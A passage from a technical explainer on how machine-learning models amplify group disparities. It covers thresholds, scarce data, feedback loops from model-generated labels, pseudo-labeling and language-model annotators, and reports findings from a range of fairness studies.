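Finally, the measure mixes errors about objects with errors about gender. Men's share of photographs with a keyboard rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions, even though the model predicted keyboards less often than it should have in photographs of men. The share rose because the model mistook women with keyboards for men.

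Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure keeps the two kinds of error apart. To measure how group membership affects the predicted label, it takes the average, over all groups and labels, of

± [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = g)],

with a plus sign if the label is more common in group g than in the data as a whole, and a minus sign otherwise. With two groups and one yes-or-no label, this is half of the amplification as defined above, or 0.04 for the hiring firm. A second version measures how the label affects predictions of group membership. It matters only if a model predicts people's group, which Wang and Russakovsky think it rarely should. *DPA* (2024) proposes another measure with the same two directions, based on how well a second model can predict the label from the group, or the group from the label.

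In one experiment, Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in the photographs, which should weaken any effect of gender on the predicted objects. But the 2017 measure nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019. On the directional measure, the effect of gender on objects fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while the effect of objects on predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, presumably because the model had to guess gender from the surroundings.

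Amplification also varies between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. On a dataset of celebrity faces, this variation was too large for Wang and Russakovsky to tell which of three types of network amplified the most. They found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness reported a fairness measure without error bars.

Whether predictions show a larger disparity than the labels can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the hiring firm's positive rates went from 0.50 and 0.40 in the labels to 0.20 and 0.12 in the predictions, the difference would shrink from 0.10 to 0.08, but the ratio would worsen from 0.80 to 0.60. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used the ratio of the groups' positive rates and found that a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data amplified the racial disparity by 20.58%.

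According to the article, COMPAS itself probably amplifies disparity at least as much, because standard models predict better than COMPAS does. This is doubtful, since a less accurate model's errors can cancel out. Wang and Russakovsky used differences to measure the amplification of the actual COMPAS scores and found it was close to zero at almost every threshold, despite the unequal false positive rates ProPublica had reported.

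### Thresholds

Suppose a calibrated model gives a score of 0.55 to everyone in group a and 0.45 to everyone in group b. The average scores differ by 0.10, and so do the rates of positive labels. At a threshold of 0.5, the firm accepts all of group a and none of group b, so the gap in decisions is 1. Since 45% of group a are false positives and 45% of group b are false negatives, the identity gives 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.

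The threshold amplifies the gap even without a mistake in training. It predicts correctly for 55% of people, and no other rule based on these scores does better. If the firm instead accepted each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score, the gap would stay at 0.10, but only 50.5% of the predictions would be right. Reducing amplification can therefore conflict with accuracy when a model is imperfect. Wang and Russakovsky say the two are not at odds, but their reason is that a perfect model has no amplification.

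How much a threshold amplifies the gap depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose the averages are still 0.55 and 0.45, but scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 0.9 in group b. The firm then accepts 56% of group a and 44% of group b, a gap of only 0.11. Better features tend to spread scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves fewer people near the threshold.

A badly chosen threshold can cause amplification that is easy to remove. The model in the 2017 study predicted "man" for 75.6% of photographs, although only 71.2% showed men. Wang and Russakovsky changed the threshold so that the two percentages matched, and amplification by the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The method Zhao and others designed to reduce amplification had lowered it only to 0.021. But matching the overall rate wouldn't help with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, because the firm already accepts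 half of all applicants and half have positive labels.

Plecko and Bareinboim think regulators should decide whether companies may add to disparities in this way. US law can excuse a disparity that serves a "business necessity", and they propose two versions of this exception. The weak version would let a company pass on a disparity from the labels but not enlarge it. The strong version would also allow the part added by the threshold.

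They also show that a single threshold can have opposing effects on the same group. Using hospital records, they modelled a rule that keeps the half of intensive care patients with the highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. The threshold's contribution to the direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to get this care, while its contribution to the effects through other variables, such as diagnosis and age, made them more likely to.

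### Scarce data

A model trained on few files depends heavily on which files are in the sample. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) use this dependence to divide each group's error rate into three parts. They imagine training the same algorithm on many random samples of the same size and compare three predictions for each person: the best possible prediction from the features, the prediction most of the trained models make, and one particular model's prediction.

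Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction makes. Bias, in a statistical sense unrelated to prejudice, is the error that arises when most of the models disagree with the best prediction. Variance is how often a single model disagrees with the majority of models. With suitable weights, the three parts add up to the group's error rate, so the difference between two groups is

error gap = |noise difference + bias difference + variance difference|.

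For example, suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of a positive label. The best prediction is yes, which is wrong 40% of the time. If the algorithm would predict yes after training on only 70% of possible training samples, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The extra 0.06 comes from variance, and more training data would reduce it. Reducing the remaining 0.40 would require more informative features. If most samples led to a no, the algorithm might be too rigid for people like this applicant, and the firm would need a more flexible model.

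In the Adult census data, Chen and colleagues found that the difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% when they increased the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people. By extrapolating, they estimated that differences of 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Subgroups with large differences in error rates may show where better features would help. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, a model predicting income from census data missed 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. In other jobs, it missed 54% of high-income women and 46% of high-income men. The census may record less of what determines managers' pay for women than for men, in which case more detail about these jobs could help. In a study of hospital notes from 25,879 intensive care patients, the error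 rates in predicting death among cancer patients ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups.

A gap in error rates isn't the same as amplification, however. With all the Adult data, the model missed 44.8% of high-income women and 38.8% of high-income men, while its false positive rates were 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. If 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, as in the earlier experiment on these data, the identity gives

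(0.077 − 0.120) − (0.029 − 0.051) = −0.02.

The model was more likely to miss a high-income woman than a high-income man, but it slightly narrowed the gap in positive rates. High income is so much more common among men that the men it missed made up a larger share of all men than the women it missed did of all women. Scarce data amplifies the gap only when the errors it adds lower group b's positive rate relative to group a's.

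Chen and colleagues also take the labels as correct, so their analysis doesn't cover label bias.

### Training that fits the majority first

Having enough data doesn't help if training stops before the model has learned from the smaller group. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses*. In their model, the total loss, which measures how badly predictions fit the labels, is the sum of a majority loss and a minority loss. The minority loss is small because it covers few people. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest.

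They call a model "stereotypical" if it minimises only the majority loss and "representative" if it minimises the total loss, where "minimises" means only that the loss has zero slope at that point. Suppose the slope and curvature of the minority loss never exceed a small number s, and the curvature of the majority loss is at least k wherever its slope is close to zero. Under further technical conditions, they prove that every representative model has exactly one corresponding stereotypical model, and that their parameters are at most 4s/k apart. The two models are closer when the minority is smaller.

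They also prove that almost every training step that reduces the total loss reduces the majority loss as well. The exceptions all lie within a distance of 2s/k of a stereotypical model. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model about the majority.

Their third result concerns a training path that passes through a stereotypical model before it reaches a representative one. The time needed to reduce the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its starting value is at least

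ln(1/ε) / K,

where K is the largest curvature of the total loss. The distance may be tiny, but the slope there is tiny too, so progress is slow.

They illustrate this with a model that has one parameter, x. Suppose the majority loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority loss is 0.01 × (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The total loss is lowest at about 0.01. Starting from −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, and about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance. Even then, x is only 1% of the way from the majority's best value to the minority's. Longer training can't do much for the minority when one parameter has to serve both groups, though it can do more in a large network, which has enough parameters to fit both.

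Bachoc and colleagues recorded how many passes through the training data a network needed to reach 90% accuracy overall, and how many more it needed to reach 90% for the minority. On the Adult data, where the minority was high-income women (3% of the training set), the network needed 416% more passes. On satellite images, where the minority was bluish pictures, it needed 45% more.

They also removed 99% of the pictures in one category of a ten-category photo set. The extra training ranged from 145% for the largest of seven networks to 450% for the smallest. The networks needed no extra training when 80% of the category's pictures remained.

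The Adult result fits the error identity. Accuracy for high-income women is women's true positive rate, so a network whose training stops at 90% overall accuracy may produce many false negatives among women and enlarge the gap. But Bachoc and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the training data, and a network can eventually memorise the rare cases without getting better at predicting new ones. That might partly explain why underrepresentation had so little effect in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments.

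### Scoring English language learners

In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured amplification in automated scoring of a school science test. Students aged 13 and 14 in California wrote the answers, and human raters scored each one 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers came from English language learners, and few of these received the top score. The researchers expected a model to associate top scores with the way fluent speakers write, and so to underrate good answers from learners.

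They write amplification as

[FP(fluent) − FP(learners)] + [FN(learners) − FN(fluent)],

which is the usual identity in a different order, with the top score as the positive label. Amplification arises if the model is more generous to fluent students or misses more top answers from learners. The formula doesn't show that scarce data is the cause, because it holds for any model.

The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each. For each question, they trained a language model, BERT, on 1% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 answers, and repeated this ten times. The amplification was small but positive and statistically significant for every question. It averaged 0.012 and widened the gap in top scores by 3.4% to 9.0%.

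Their remedy combines good answers by fluent students with the writing style of learners, both of which are abundant in the data. GPT-4o, a more powerful language model, rewrote top answers by fluent students in the style of learners, and a filter removed rewrites that didn't look like real students' work. The researchers added 20 of the remaining rewrites to the training data. For comparison, they tried adding 20 real top answers by learners instead, or 20 copies of the top learner answers already in the sample. The table shows the amplification in each case.

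| Question | Nothing added | Rewritten answers | Real answers | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

The rewritten answers reduced amplification for four of the five questions and barely changed overall accuracy. The results varied a lot between repetitions, and the researchers considered the reduction for question 3 inconclusive. Real answers made almost no difference for questions 4 and 5, so either 20 are too few or scarcity isn't the whole explanation. Training on all the available answers would have tested this more directly, but the researchers used the other 99% only as a source of extra examples.

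### Image generators

Diffusion models create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Although they don't classify people, they can be tested for amplification by checking whether a group that makes up 10% of the training images also makes up 10% of the generated ones.

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues trained diffusion models on handwritten digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. A shallow model with two encoding blocks roughly reproduced these shares. As the number of blocks rose to six, the share of nines fell further below 10%. The researchers found the same pattern with photographs of celebrities, 41.7% of whom were men.

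| Encoding blocks | Men in generated images |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 2, with far more parameters | 40.9% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

The larger two-block model has almost as many parameters as the six-block model, so depth seems to matter more than size. Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing the models to a method that classifies a case by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They argue that deeper models form more abstract representations, which merge similar training images, and that the majority then tends to win. In a majority vote among five images drawn at random from the 90/10 data, nines would win less than 1% of the time. Such a vote acts much like a threshold, since both turn a moderate majority into a near certainty.

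Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, left the trained model unchanged and varied only how it generated images. In one of their datasets, the background colour matched the digit in 90% of images. The match rate in the generated images was below 90% with few generation steps and above 90% with many. In a two-digit version with the same imbalance, raising the guidance scale, which controls how closely the model follows the requested category, had a similar effect. Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pulls images towards the average of a category, and that the small numerical errors from using few steps let the model generate rarer images.

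In portraits of a lawyer made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of generation steps increased, even after image quality had stopped improving. A user could therefore reduce the imbalance slightly, without retraining, by using fewer steps.

This doesn't show that Stable Diffusion amplified its training data, because Roos and colleagues didn't know what share of the lawyers in that data were men. They warn that many claims of amplification lack such a baseline. They also cite Seshadri and others, who found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion came from comparing detailed training captions with short test prompts, though some remained after they accounted for this difference.

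Wang and Russakovsky had encountered the same problem with a language model that filled in pronouns for different occupations. The amplification was 0.14 when the baseline was equal use of "he" and "she", but −0.13 when the baseline was the share of men and women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

### Predicting the direction

By the identity, amplification is zero when the model's errors have the same net effect on both groups' positive rates, and negative when they raise group b's rate relative to group a's, as happens under equalized odds. But the identity can be applied only after training, when the errors are known.

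Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, try to predict the direction from the data and the model's design. They define bias amplification differently, by comparing the difference in error between groups for one model trained on everyone with the same difference for separate models trained on each group. Bias is amplified if the first difference is larger than the second. A model could amplify bias in this sense without changing the gap in positive rates.

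For a simplified neural network, they derive formulas for each group's error from the number of features, parameters and training cases, the amount of label noise, and the variation in each group's features. In their experiments, models with more parameters than training cases generally amplified bias, while those with fewer generally reduced it. The amplification generally grew with longer training, and after very short training the ratio was close to 1 for both kinds of model.

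The theory also predicts that unequal label noise can reduce bias. The researchers tested this on red and green digits, after randomly flipping the labels of 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green digits. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A single model trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because it could apply what it learned from the red digits' cleaner labels to the green digits.

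These results seem to conflict with Bachoc and colleagues' advice to use larger networks and train them for longer. However, Bachoc and colleagues measure how soon a network fits the minority's training labels, while Subramonian and colleagues compare errors on new cases. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that very large networks may learn misleading patterns, and describe a general theory of amplification as largely an open problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, likewise finds that researchers cannot yet predict from a dataset how biased a model will be.

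*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the effects of group membership on outcomes such as drug use and diabetes in real data with the effects that language models reproduced. Depending on the model, 15–44% of the effects were larger than in reality. Among effects that put a protected group at a disadvantage, 7–44% had the opposite sign. No model consistently reduced these effects. The study compared the models with real-world data rather than their training data, so some of the differences may have come from the training text.

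## Model-made labels as training data

The hiring firm's training labels came from its evaluators, but the firm can also store a model's learned labels in its files and train the next model on them. The next model's training data then contains the gap in the first model's predictions, including anything the first model added to the evaluators' bias.

Learned labels become training labels in several ways. In pseudo-labeling, a firm with few labeled files trains a model on those, uses it to label the rest, and trains again on all of them. A firm can also use a language model instead of human raters to label files. It can train on text or images that another model generated, sometimes without knowing it, because the web now contains so much of this material. Even if people record every label, an earlier model's predictions may have determined which cases they looked at.

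### How a gap grows over several rounds

Suppose the firm trains a new model every year on a new set of files. Evaluators label a share s of the files, with a gap of g, and last year's model labels the rest. Each model adds e to the gap in its training labels. If L is the gap in one year's labels, then

next year's gap = s × g + (1 − s) × (L + e).

The gap stops changing when next year's gap equals L, which happens at

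L = g + e(1 − s)/s.

The model trained on these labels adds e again, so its gap is g + e/s. With g = 0.10 and e = 0.02, the gap in the labels settles at 0.12 if evaluators label half of the files, and at 0.28 if they label a tenth. The table starts from a year in which evaluators labeled everything.

| Years later | Evaluators label half | Evaluators label a tenth | Evaluators label none |
|---|---|---|---|
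| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The distance between the gap and its final value is multiplied by 1 − s each year. When s is small, the gap ends up larger but takes longer to get there, so a firm that checks after a year or two might see nothing alarming. If e is negative, the gap shrinks according to the same formula.

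The calculation assumes that e stays constant, which is often false. In the earlier example with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the threshold turned a gap of 0.10 into a gap of 1, so e was 0.90. If evaluators label half of the next year's files and the model labels the rest, the gap in the labels is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The new model again accepts all of group a and none of group b, so e falls to 0.45 and the gap in the labels stays at 0.55. A constant e of 0.90 would have given the model an impossible gap of 1.90. A model's labels also depend only on the features it used, so another model with the same features can often copy them almost exactly, in which case it adds little to the gap.

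### A limit on the growth

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a related result that doesn't need a constant e. In their setup, each round adds m cases labeled by people and k cases labeled by the latest model to a growing dataset. Suppose training never changes the bias in the labels by more than δ, whatever those labels are. Then the model's bias never differs from the bias in the original human labels by more than

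δ × (m + k)/m.

Since m/(m + k) is the share of new labels that come from people, this is δ/s, the same form as e/s. The limit holds after any number of rounds, as long as δ does not increase as the dataset grows and new cases always come from the same population. The second condition is more plausible for photographs than for job applicants, whose experience depends partly on earlier hiring decisions.

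The size of δ depends on how a model turns scores into labels. Taori and Hashimoto describe a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. The pictures contain nothing that distinguishes nurses from doctors, so the most accurate rule labels every woman a nurse, which enlarges the disparity, as in the threshold example. Labeling a random two thirds of the women nurses and the rest doctors would preserve the original shares in every later round.

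They tested this on photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model predicted "woman" for 90%, so δ was at least 0.20. If the model supplied 80% of new labels, the limit would be 0.70 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.70, which rules out nothing because a share can't exceed 1. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "woman" for 97% of people when it supplied 80% of new labels, and for 95% when it supplied half. In activities where most people were men, the share of "man" predictions rose.

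The bias grew much less in a dataset of animal and vehicle pictures, half of them showing dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of dogs in its predictions had risen by 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

Whether a model picks its most likely output or samples also matters for text. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained a small language model on a mixture of human and generated sentences. When the model searched for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The first increase exceeded the theoretical limit, perhaps because they estimated δ from the first model alone. Toxicity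 fell by about three percentage points when the model searched, because searching produced milder text than people had written.

### Do pseudo-labels help the disadvantaged group?

In *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks*, Noroozi, Mojab and colleagues (2019) argue that unlabeled cases should reduce discrimination because they carry no biased labels. This is true before a model labels them, but that model has learned from the labeled cases and can reproduce the bias in their labels.

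Suppose the hiring firm has its 200 labeled files and 1,800 unlabeled ones from the same population. The evaluators' random markdowns left a gap of 0.10 in the labels. In the earlier examples, the gap in the model's predictions was 0 when the features determined who was qualified, and 0.20 when each group had 20 borderline people. After pseudo-labeling, the gap across all 2,000 files would be 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01 in the first case, and 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.19 in the second. Pseudo-labeling can therefore remove nearly all of the gap the evaluators created or almost double it.

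Many methods keep only the pseudo-labels that the model is confident about, which can introduce a new bias. When the features determine who is qualified, qualified people score 1 in group a but only 0.8 in group b, while unqualified people score 0 in both. If the firm keeps a positive pseudo-label only when the score is above 0.9, it keeps all the negatives but only group a's positives. The gap among the files it keeps is then 0.50, although the same model would have labeled everyone correctly at the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

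Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, find that groups with more accurate predictions at the start tend to gain more from unlabeled data. They measure this with a benefit ratio, which is the improvement from adding unlabeled cases divided by the improvement from having correct labels for those cases:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with all labels − starting accuracy).

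A ratio of 1 means that pseudo-labels were as good as real ones, and a negative ratio means that they did harm. Their theory weighs the gain from a larger sample against the errors in the pseudo-labels. For a group with n labeled cases and N cases in total, the ratio is roughly

1 − u / [√(2 ln(4/d)/n) − √(2 ln(4/d)/N)],

where u is the share of wrong labels in the enlarged dataset and d is the accepted chance that the underlying limits fail. Suppose each group has 100 labeled and 900 unlabeled files, and the first model is wrong about 10% of group a and 30% of group b. The shares of wrong labels are then 0.09 and 0.27. With d = 0.05, the ratio is about 0.56 for group a and −0.33 for group b. These figures compare worst-case limits on the error, so they show the mechanism better than they predict real results.

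The researchers tested several methods on images and text. In one experiment they used 400 labeled online comments, which they classified as toxic or not. The table gives the benefit ratio, in percent, by the race of the people the comments mention.

| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 24.7 | 21.8 | 28.2 | −9.6 |
| Non-toxic comments | 27.3 | −8.3 | −13.8 | 29.5 |

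With the unlabeled data, the model flagged more of both the toxic and the harmless comments about Black and Latino people, so it became better at recognising the toxic ones and worse at recognising the harmless ones. It flagged fewer of both kinds about white people. The unlabeled data therefore moved the groups' rates of positive predictions in opposite directions, rather than only helping some groups less than others. When the researchers balanced the groups in the labeled and unlabeled data and doubled the number of labeled comments, the standard deviation of the ratios fell from 19.3 to 7.6 and no ratio was negative.

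Noroozi and colleagues got a more encouraging result on the Adult census data. They trained a neural network on 100 labeled people plus unlabeled people, keeping only pseudo-labels with at least 99% confidence. As they added more unlabeled people, the network's accuracy rose and the gap between its predictions for men and women fell. But they also penalized the network for this gap during training. Measuring the gap requires no labels, so the unlabeled people made the penalty more reliable even if their pseudo-labels were poor. In these data, an estimate of the gap has a margin of error of about 0.15 with 100 people and about 0.01 with 30,000.

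Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They use Chen and colleagues' division of a disparity into noise, bias and variance. More data reduces the variance, but wrong pseudo-labels add noise. They conclude that unlabeled data reduces discrimination if

fall in the variance part ≥ difference between the groups' pseudo-label errors.

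When labels are scarce and the first model is about equally good for both groups, the left side of the condition is large and the right side is small. When the first model is much worse for one group, the right side can be larger, as it was for group b in the calculation above. The condition is a rough guide because the three parts of a disparity can have opposite signs, in which case reducing one can increase the total.

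In their experiments on hospital stays and on survival on the Titanic, the gap between groups fell sharply when they added the first unlabeled cases and then levelled off. Their method includes a limit on how strongly predictions may vary with group membership, but they set it very loosely for this test. In other runs, tightening it to less than a third of that level made no difference. The improvement therefore probably came from the extra data.

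The quality of pseudo-labels also depends on the labels they start from. In *Fair-SSL*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu (2022) trained a separate model on each of two groups and kept a person's label only if both models agreed with it. They started from a small set of these labels, with equal numbers of positives and negatives from each group, and pseudo-labeled the rest of the data. On ten datasets, their method performed about as well as three methods that use every label. They describe it as needing only 10% of the labels, but the two screening models were trained on all of them.

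Another approach is to balance the pseudo-labels. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) reports that standard pseudo-labeling often reinforces a model's initial bias in recognising gender from faces, and proposes selecting equal numbers of pseudo-labeled men and women. Pseudo-labels can also fill in missing group membership while people supply the outcome labels. In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a model guessed speakers' gender so that training could give more weight to some groups. This reduced the difference in true positive rates by 28.78% and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%. Mistakes in these guesses make the reweighting less precise, but they don't add wrong outcome labels to the training data.

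### Language models as annotators

Language models can leave some cases unlabeled, and the missing cases may differ from the rest. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Counted?* using race labels, which researchers and auditors often infer from names. They gave several tools the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half of the voters. It refused to answer for about 21% and answered "Unknown" for most of the other unlabeled voters.

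The model was right about 89.3% of the voters it did label. An older tool trained on voter records was right about 90.0% of the same voters, so the model's high accuracy came largely from leaving out difficult names. It disproportionately left older Black voters unlabeled. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but an analysis based on the model's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years. When the researchers filled in the missing labels with another tool, the error from the missing labels disappeared, but the error from wrong labels remained.

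Wrong group labels usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 20% of the people labeled as members of each group belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. The measured gap is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one, so an auditor would find a gap of 0.06 at the hiring firm instead of 0.10. In the voter data, every tool's labels made the difference between Black and white voters' rates of registration as Democrats look 36% to 65% smaller than it was. A method that estimated race and party together, using probabilities instead of definite labels, came within 0.012 of the true difference of 0.529.

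*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from three language models with those from human raters on four tasks. The models showed no clear tendency to agree with one gender, race or level of education over another, and the probabilities of agreement were all between 0.46 and 0.55. This is reassuring about whose views the models reflect, but a model could agree equally with every group of raters and still mislabel posts in one dialect if most raters mislabel them too.

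Instructing a model to answer as a member of a demographic group doesn't reliably improve its labels. In Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues' *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), four language models often labeled tweets no better, and sometimes worse, when told to imitate someone of a particular gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Among human raters, demographic characteristics explained about 8% of the variation in whether they called a tweet sexist, and the tweet's content mattered far more.

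These three studies measured only the annotations. A second model trained on them could still widen the gap through its own errors.

### Training on generated text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured bias after training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the "few-shot" version, it generated complete biographies when given three real examples.

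After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies it hadn't seen and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table summarises the differences between men's and women's true positive rates across professions. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives a score of about 25.

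| Round | Gap, seeded | Knowledge, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Knowledge, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real text) | 13.18 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0 | 16.36 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5 | 18.82 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5 | 15.64 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8 | 13.93 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1 | 13.45 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general performance does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while the knowledge score barely changed in the seeded one. But training on real biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18, about as much as the first round of generated text added. In the seeded version, the gap grew most in round 4, after the knowledge score had fallen substantially.

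In the few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting value. By then the model chose the right profession only 71.7% of the time, down from 80.1%, and its knowledge score was no better than guessing. A model that guesses has equal true positive rates for men and women, so part of this recovery may reflect worse predictions instead of fairer ones. Here e was clearly not constant, since it changed sign.

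### When predictions decide what gets recorded

Retraining can also distort data even when every new label is correct. Police who patrol where a model predicts crime will find crimes there, and training the next model on those records leads to more patrols in the same places. Each round repeats the selection problem of the earlier police searches, but the model's predictions now partly determine where police look.

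Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process with an urn of red and black balls. A red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and a black ball for one in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer finds crimes at each area's true rate, so no record is false.

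If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols in area A eventually settles at a random value whose average is the starting share of red balls. Suppose the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones because the police used to patrol area A three times as often as area B. The final share in area A will then average 75%, and it will usually be between about 60% and 90%. The process does not tend to correct the old imbalance, however long it runs.

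If the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and a share x of the balls are red. The chance of adding a red ball is then 0.10x, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.11(1 − x). Black balls increase 10% faster relative to their numbers, so their share keeps rising towards 1. The correct share for area B would be 0.11/0.21, or 52%.

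But this result describes the very long run. If one ignores chance, the ratio of black to red balls grows only as the tenth root of the number of red balls. To go from equal numbers to twice as many black balls as red, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Starting from 100 of each, that would take almost three million patrols. The imbalance grows faster when crime rates differ more or balls disappear sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, almost all simulated patrols were going to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

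Crimes that residents report play the same role in the recurrence as the evaluators' fresh labels, because they enter the records regardless of where the police patrol. Suppose reports and patrols each have half the weight, and both reflect true crime rates. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in the other area, area A ends up with 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. If the rates are 10% and 20%, it gets 26.8% instead of 33.3%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more between areas, which is also when predictions would be most useful.

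Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers find. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police leave 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B out of the records. Each area then contributes 0.09 times its crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the records are proportional to the true rates. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, patrols fluctuated around the correct shares after this change. The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas. If they stop more people in one area, the model will treat the extra crimes they find there as a higher crime rate.

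Hiring, lending and admissions have a similar loop, since an organisation learns only about the people it accepts. One remedy is to give every applicant some chance of acceptance and reweight the results, as in the earlier bank example. But someone accepted with a probability of 0.02 would count 50 times, so a few lucky or unlucky cases can change the next model a great deal. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) reduce this instability by also learning from the features of rejected applicants. In their experiments, decisions were fairer, more useful to the organisation and more stable from round to round than those of a method that ignored rejected applicants. However, their method assumes that true potential is distributed equally across groups, which an organisation cannot confirm from its records of accepted applicants.

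## Testing and correcting with biased labels

A firm usually tests a model on files kept out of training. If the same evaluators labeled those files, the test has the same bias as the training data. In the running example, a model that reproduces the evaluators' verdicts has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups when measured against the recorded labels, but it accepts only 40 of the 50 qualified people in group b. Some tests on biased labels still give the right answer, and one way of correcting a model depends on this.

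### When a biased test is right

Suppose the evaluators mark down some qualified people in group b but never pass anyone unqualified. Every recorded positive is then qualified, and

recorded true positive rate = true positive rate × (share of correct labels among the qualified people the model accepts) / (share of correct labels among all qualified people).

The table applies this to three cases from earlier sections. In each, the evaluators mark down 10 of the 50 qualified people in group b.

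| Group b | True positive rate | Same rate by recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random markdowns, model accepts 8 of the 10 and 32 others | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model copies the evaluators | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 of 16 from one college, model rejects all 16 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

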